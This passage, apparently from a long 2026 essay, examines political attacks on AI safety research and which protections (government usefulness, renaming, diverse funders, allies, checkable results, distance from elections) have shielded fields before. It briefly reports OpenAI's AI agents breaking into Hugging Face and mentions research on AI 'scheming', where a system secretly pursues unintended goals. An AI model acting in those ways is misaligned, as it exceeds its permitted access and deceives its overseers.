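The leading companies also don't share one plan. Anthropic funded the network that defended a co-author of the RAISE Act, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded the network that attacked him. Curi reports that Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Sledge treats both networks as industry money, which is fair, since AI fortunes pay for much of each. The split is evidence against a conspiracy among the companies, but one company could still expect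 to gain from rules that another fears.

Some of the harshest criticism of these companies comes from people worried about safety. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged researchers he had trained to stop working for the leading developers. He wrote that motivated reasoning had once kept him from taking the dangers seriously.

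Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on making models more capable, resigned on September 9, 2026, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. David Sacks suggested that somebody had orchestrated the resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). The known facts fit that suggestion poorly. Coxon gave up money by leaving two months before his Anthropic shares vested, as *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) points out. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) is skeptical of the panic that followed and thinks the public latched onto some of the most extreme views of the risk, but he still describes Coxon as having stumbled into the reaction unaware.

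Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that senior staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and admitted that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Such claims invite governments to stop the sale of the company's product, so they would be an odd way to advertise it, although a cynic can say that they make the product sound powerful.

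People who use the capture argument to object to a particular law are making an ordinary policy criticism, and often a good one. The argument becomes delegitimization when someone uses it to dismiss a measurement. A company may have a commercial motive to make its model look formidable, but it also wants customers and regulators to think the model is safe enough to sell. Readers therefore have reason to want outsiders to repeat a company's tests, whatever the results.

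### Effective altruism

In mid-September 2026, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. By then, the Pentagon had spent months in a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

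Effective altruism is an easy target. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that in a 2024 survey of the movement's members, 70% placed themselves on the left, three-quarters were white and over two-thirds were men. Sam Bankman-Fried, once its best-known donor, was convicted of fraud. Forlini describes the attacks on the movement as a way to discredit a much broader public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

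Much of what the accusers say about funding is true. Coefficient, under its earlier name, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and *Time* found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reports that the company's allies support organizations that publish warnings about AI, including the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalists' fellowships.

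Shared funding matters most when the evidence is someone's judgment. Suppose ten organizations warn that AI is dangerous and one donor supports them all. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent organizations, because the donor may have chosen groups that already agreed, and groups that want another grant may hesitate to dissent. The worry is reasonable, since drug trials funded by the manufacturer favor the drug more often than other trials do. A funder afraid of catastrophe could similarly influence which dangers researchers look for and which unexciting results they leave unpublished.

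Relying on a single funder matters much less when outsiders can check the evidence. As a small example, Gage's election figures come from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient, but the tracker uses federal filings that a hostile reporter could add up again. Scale AI's chemistry benchmark is a larger example, because the company works with the Trump administration and its benchmark still reflected badly on the industry's safeguards. The best reply to the charge that a single funder is behind the work is therefore to have people with other funders repeat it, which AI safety researchers could do far more often.

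### China, as an accusation

Republicans in Congress have formally requested investigations into Chinese influence over American opinion on AI. In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas asked the Justice Department to examine a campaign he linked to Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai (Nomani 2026, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). In September Representatives Jason Smith and John Moolenaar alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was using tax-exempt groups and social media to influence Americans (Nomani and Mizell 2026, *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*).

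Both complaints are about opposition to data centers, and neither is an accusation that AI safety researchers work for China. Someone could easily confuse data center opponents with safety advocates, since the two groups often want some of the same laws and both would slow the industry down. A foreign government may amplify a protest that began for local reasons, such as noise or electricity prices, so even proof of a Chinese campaign would not show that residents had invented their grievances.

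The administration more often argues that slowing down would hand China the lead in a technology that will bring military and economic power, because China will not stop if the United States does. This argument is serious, and it doesn't accuse anyone of disloyalty. Its weak point is the assumption that China will not stop, since nobody knows what Beijing would accept in a verified agreement. The argument also applies only to slowing down. Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities without a pause, and a military gains little from being first if it cannot predict how its AI systems will behave.

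Safety researchers have some foreign ties that a hostile politician could use. Since 2023, Bengio and other Western scientists have met senior Chinese colleagues, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed joint statements with them. Similar contacts helped Soviet geneticists while Moscow wanted good relations with the West, but later counted against them.

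### What Beijing means by AI safety

Chinese officials' best-known statements on containment concern barriers to their country's access to technology, not AI safety. If they thought AI safety was a Western scheme to hold China back, the American accusation would look strange. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, China objected to exclusive groups and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' AI development, a complaint that fits American limits on chip exports. Two weeks later it signed the declaration of Britain's AI safety summit, which warned of possible catastrophic harm. Individual Chinese commentators may well have called safety a trap, and officials might do the same if Western governments used safety rules to shut out Chinese models.

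The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security," and the Chinese government applies it to a wide range of dangers. A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks for companies to test for in public chatbots, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values." The list also includes discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A government framework published that September added the risk that AI might one day escape human control. A Chinese official who praises AI safety may therefore mean censorship, cybersecurity or the control of advanced systems. An American critic could quote the official accurately and still mislead readers about AI safety research.

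*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that at the United Nations in September 2026, Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position. In October the Chinese commercial site Huxiu carried a sympathetic article, *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), that treats the resignations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as sincere. It says that many of these researchers knew of the risks when they joined, and later lost trust in their employers. The article doesn't read like a warning against a foreign plot, though one article is not government policy.

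### The criticism from the left

Critics on the left argue that extinction warnings serve AI companies by distracting from the harm those companies already cause. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. They wrote that the harm came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. They argued that talk of all-powerful future machines exaggerates what the products can do and draws attention away from the people responsible.

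The factual part of this criticism can be tested, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against it for individuals. The 2026 campaign suggests that the two concerns can also support each other. Guardrails Alliance raised money from employees of AI companies and from teachers' unions. Qureshi describes a wider anti-AI coalition of unions worried about jobs, social conservatives alarmed by AI companions, environmentalists fighting data centers and defenders of states' rights. But the coalition's clearest victories were local votes on data centers, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those votes did not directly help research on controlling advanced systems or people harmed by biased software.

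Criticizing researchers' priorities is not delegitimization, because it leaves their findings open to discussion. Safety researchers can respond by showing that their methods help with present harms, or by conceding that some money should go elsewhere.

### Proposals to make AI development shameful

Some safety advocates want to use stigma themselves, and have argued since at least 2023 that people should treat building human-level AI as immoral. Public disgust could push engineers toward more respectable work, make investors fear for their reputations, and lead cloud providers and law firms to turn AI companies away. Legislators would then find it easier to ban what voters already despised, as the advocates say happened with chemical weapons and human cloning. Stigma might also spread to countries that would never sign an AI treaty.

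Other advocates reply that the most scrupulous people would leave first, and those least troubled by the danger would decide what to build. In Panofsky's account of behavioral genetics, hostility drove away many of the researchers best able to restrain their colleagues, which offers some support for this objection.

Stigma also spreads by association, and many safety researchers work for the companies it would target. Some supporters of stigmatizing AI development would exempt anyone trying to reduce the danger, but the public may not make that distinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter describes a related disagreement among advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead. A campaign to shame everyone who works at these companies would hurt the second strategy most, because it depends on having good researchers inside them.

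People are entitled to condemn a technology on moral grounds for its likely consequences, and doing so does not imply that AI developers' findings are false. Condemnation turns into delegitimization if people begin to ignore a researcher's results because of who employs the researcher. Advocates who encouraged this would have weak grounds to object when a politician ignored safety research because of its donors.

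## Which protections worked, and which of them AI safety research has

The fields that escaped political attack, or recovered from it fairly quickly, had one or more of six protections: usefulness to those in power, another name or institute to work under, several funders and jurisdictions, allies of high standing, results that outsiders could check, and distance from party campaigns. By December 2026, AI safety research had plenty of money and some powerful allies, but outsiders could check only part of its work, and people close to it were spending heavily on elections.

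### Usefulness to those in power

Soviet physics, Soviet computing, and the return of Chinese sociology are moderate evidence that this protection works, though rulers mostly protected the work they wanted rather than the whole field.

Governments want to know whether a model will help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and AI safety researchers can find out. Britain has paid the most for this. Its AI Security Institute, which the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak founded in 2023, is part of the science department, which planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the finance ministry promised another £120 million, two years' worth of the planned budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

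A month later the institute's directors warned the government that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed their uncertainty (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham could have kept the letter private, but he read parts of it to a parliamentary committee on November 30, promised to publish it that afternoon, and called the institute "a global asset," according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He also credited Sunak with founding it. Since a Labour prime minister praised an institute that a Conservative founded, it probably does not have a strong party label.

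American officials want some of the same information. In October 2026 Trump's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Model control covers the danger Trump had ridiculed a month earlier. The force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian, to set up a system for reporting incidents.

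The main drawback is that the patron chooses the questions. In 2025 the British institute announced a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group critical of the AI industry, saw this as a turn toward military and security uses of AI, and warned that the systems involved had weaknesses that could threaten national security. Researchers who depend on a defence ministry may find it awkward to report that the ministry's own AI is unsafe.

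### Another name or another institute

Soviet geneticists worked in physics institutes, and Chinese sociologists studied ethnic minorities. These cases are good evidence that researchers can preserve a field's research by working within other fields, but weak evidence that they can preserve its teaching that way.

The clearest case in AI safety is the UK's AI Safety Institute. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would share a new criminal misuse team with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change," but its remit did narrow,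 at least on paper. The same press release said that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech." Sunak had wanted it to study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would deal with bias through other programs, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He added that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute could therefore continue to study whether people might lose control of AI.

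In July 2025 the AI Security Institute expanded its alignment work by launching the Alignment Project, a grant program with just over £15 million. Total funding had reached £27 million by the time the institute announced the first 60 grants. The backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the charity Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which has kept "safety" in its name. This is the best evidence that renaming can save a field's work, because alignment has little to do with crime or ordinary defence and still gained funding under the name of security.

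The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* recommends that European officials present joint projects with the United States as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy. The term "AI safety" has become contentious in Washington, but both parties still support action on several specific dangers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has already changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United States has stayed in it.

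Opponents of renaming think it changes the work. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argue that security risks are easy to document and measure but potentially narrow, whereas "safety" implies a commitment to reducing all kinds of harm, including long-term harm. In Britain, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was deeply concerned that the remit no longer included bias. He warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI.

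Each side is right about different research. The British institute kept its work on weapons, hacking and control, while people who study bias lost out. The institute may not have needed saving, since the British government was not attacking it. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle sounded much like the new American administration, and Britain had joined the United States that week in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI in Paris. Kyle may have given up the bias research to win goodwill in Washington rather than to protect the rest.

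The change also showed that the remit has little protection, since Kyle removed a subject from it by announcement and a later minister could remove alignment in the same way. Soviet engineers who talked only of "mathematical machines" also kept their laboratories, but for years they played down the uses of computers in biology and economics.

### Several funders and jurisdictions

The best-measured evidence for this protection comes from American stem cell research, where private money and foreign partners helped output catch up in about six years. But large private sums for gun research took about 17 years to arrive.

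AI safety research already has private money. Its largest donor, Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed another $352 million in August 2026 and was on track to pass $1 billion for the year. (Transformer gave a much lower total, perhaps because it counted only published grants.) Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, directed more than $60 million in 2025.

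Coefficient's expected total funding for 2026 is about a hundred times CAISI's annual budget. Congress could not stop AI safety research by cutting one agency's budget, the way it largely stopped research on gun injuries. Transformer reports that federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so they also have few grants to cancel.

The weakness is that so much depends on one donor, whose money is tied to AI. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who founded Coefficient, invested early in Anthropic. They later moved their stake into a nonprofit so as not to profit personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price.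 The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund.

In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. Much of the money may go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. But even a small fraction of the money would be a large sum for AI safety.

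This money could make researchers less independent. Redwood Research, a non-profit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient, was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies. If an investigator's findings were bad enough to lower share prices sharply, they might also reduce the funding for the next investigation.

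The field has fewer people than its funding suggests. By a rough count, about 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organizations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. The count leaves out many university researchers who don't use the label, and a hostile official might overlook them too. It included about 50 technical researchers at the British institute and about 90 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. The estimates come largely from websites, and the field has probably grown a good deal since. Applications to MATS, a program that trains new researchers, had risen about twentyfold in three years by late 2025, according to Transformer. Still, the field is small enough that losing one large employer would matter.

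Researchers inside AI companies get salaries that no government agency pays, and usually better access to the newest models, but the company decides what they may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications and commented mostly on appearances. Researchers who expected a refusal sometimes avoided the project, which is a chilling effect even though no politician is involved. A company can also change its priorities, as Google DeepMind did in 2025 when it pulled back from some interpretability research, perhaps for good scientific reasons.

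Other countries also offer some protection, since a researcher who loses a post in Washington might find one in London or Ottawa. But most of the leading AI companies are American, and foreign institutes depend largely on those companies' cooperation to test models before release.

California has a law similar to New York's RAISE Act. Both laws require safety plans and incident reports, which give researchers more to study, but neither pays for research. Similar bills have come from both parties. The German Marshall Fund counted nine in the states, of which Democrats proposed four, Republicans four, and members of both parties one. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but many legal experts doubt that a president can override such laws without Congress.

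### Allies of high standing

There is moderate evidence that support from scientists in other fields helps protect a field. The Soviet physicists who signed the letter of three hundred helped the geneticists, and a weapons mathematician publicly supported cybernetics. However, genetics did not return to the curriculum until nine years after the letter.

Burnham is the most prominent political ally AI safety research has gained in 2026. He wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement on AI in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Its core principle would be that people always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also asked for developers to be open about risks, for independent experts to check their work,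 and for AI to serve the public good. The King has also been convening discussions on the subject.

None of these allies can restore a grant in the United States. The physicists had influence with the Soviet government because it needed them to build weapons, and Trump does not need Burnham in that way. Burnham seems aware of this, since he called the safeguards he wanted "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase." Foreign praise can also do harm, as it did to the Soviet geneticists when the wartime alliance broke up.

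Republicans who take AI risk seriously, such as Josh Hawley, are probably more useful to the field in Washington than a foreign prime minister. Benegal and Scruggs's experiment supports this, since corrections of climate misinformation worked best when they came from Republicans. The heads of AI companies also have Trump's attention, but they are not outside the field, and their support adds to the suspicion that safety rules would benefit them. Burnham told the committee that he had spoken directly to leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and had gathered from some in the industry that governments needed to intervene, which an opponent could use against him.

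### Results that outsiders can check

The case that this protection works on its own is weak, because Soviet geneticists had sound evidence for Mendel's laws and still lost their laboratories. It matters more where officials and courts are free to consider evidence. It is also the fairest way to tell a field under political attack from one that deserves to lose its standing.

Outsiders with enough computing power can repeat an experiment on an open model, but findings about the most capable models are harder to check. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham suggested letting independent experts check the companies' work, possibly from inside the companies.

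Company review can also distort the published record. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company had "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would become than for claims about its downsides. This gives readers reason to suspect that company research leaves out some bad news, whereas people who think safety research exists to spread fear would expect it to exaggerate bad news.

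Independent researchers also have biases. Transformer describes a 2025 paper on "scheming," in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper compares this research to the ape language studies of about 50 years earlier and warns that a small group of people who expect AI to go wrong may read too much into ambiguous behavior. Peer review would catch some of these mistakes, but many safety researchers find it too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. The field also lost some of the trust that Americans place in scientists by leaving academic journals.

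The International AI Safety Report shows how experts can review this research together without controlling the laboratories that do it. Governments commissioned the report after Britain's 2023 summit, and Bengio led it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The experts summarized existing research and set out where they disagreed, but recommended no particular policies.

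The report has already helped protect AI safety research. In his letter to the Commons committee, Kyle cited it, a source that no single company or donor controlled, as his reason for continuing to consider danger from the models themselves after the renaming. But a review of published research cannot include what companies have withheld, and Bengio's recent appeal to researchers to leave the leading companies may make it easier to portray him as a campaigner. American opinion on climate change also split by party, even though climate scientists have had a much larger international panel since 1988.

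### Distance from party campaigns

Zhang's experiment on *Nature* is fairly strong evidence that this protection helps maintain public trust. The newsletter that urged readers to picket gun makers shows how opponents can use a little advocacy against a whole field's funding.

AI safety research is losing this protection. Three weeks before the 2026 election, Hashim and Irwin wrote that political committees favoring AI safety had become major funders, while their main industry opponent had reported no new donations in the latest quarter. Some organizations, including the Center for AI Safety, also combine research and advocacy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organizations, shut down its technical program in 2024 and turned to advocacy.

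Separating research from advocacy would give voters less reason to see experiments as partisan. It might also help if Congress forbade CAISI to "advocate or promote" AI regulation, copying the wording it used for gun control. Cautious managers might then drop any test whose results seemed to support a law, but research groups with separate staff, money and leadership could at least show that the ban did not apply to them. Separation might also improve the research, since someone who has campaigned for a rule may be reluctant to publish evidence that it is unnecessary.

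One argument against separating research from advocacy is that if the people who test models stay out of politics, legislators will hear mostly from company lobbyists. Advocates also helped pass the laws that now require developers to report incidents, so researchers benefit from campaigns even when they take no part in them. Separation may convince nobody, because the same donors would probably fund both researchers and campaigners, many of them would still be friends, and critics such as David Sacks already treat them as one group. Researchers who kept quiet to please such critics would be censoring themselves.

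The experiments on scientists' credibility suggest that endorsing a candidate reduces trust more than supporting a policy does. Researchers can therefore probably testify about a bill without losing much trust, but they and their organizations have good reason to stay out of elections. The case for donors staying out is harder to make, because candidates who support safety rules would then have less help against industry money. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years may accept a loss of trust to win the next election, while someone who expects it in twenty years should worry more about the field's reputation.

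### What no earlier field faced

AI safety researchers depend unusually heavily on the companies that build what they study. AI companies employ many of them, supply the models, and have made some of their donors rich. Even public laboratories need the companies' help. Britain's new AI biosecurity lab, for example, will receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a government attacked the field, more researchers would probably go to work for the companies. The number of safety researchers might then hardly fall, while the public learned much less about their findings.

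The speed of AI progress is a bigger difference. Even if AI safety research recovered as fast as stem cell research did, that would be slow for AI, since ChatGPT did not exist six years before December 2026. AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham told the committee that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to Britain's cybersecurity center in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

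Soviet geneticists returned to the same genes after losing 16 years, but AI safety researchers who lost even three would return to very different systems, and some of their old methods might no longer work. The Straits Times reports that the institute's letter already warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and said there was no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. Rehabilitating the field later would do little good if AI became dangerous in the meantime.

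AI systems can now do part of a researcher's work, so a rebuilt AI safety team might recover faster than a genetics department that had to train new teachers. But the team would need access to strong models and the money to run them, and a field that had just lost its official standing might have trouble getting either.
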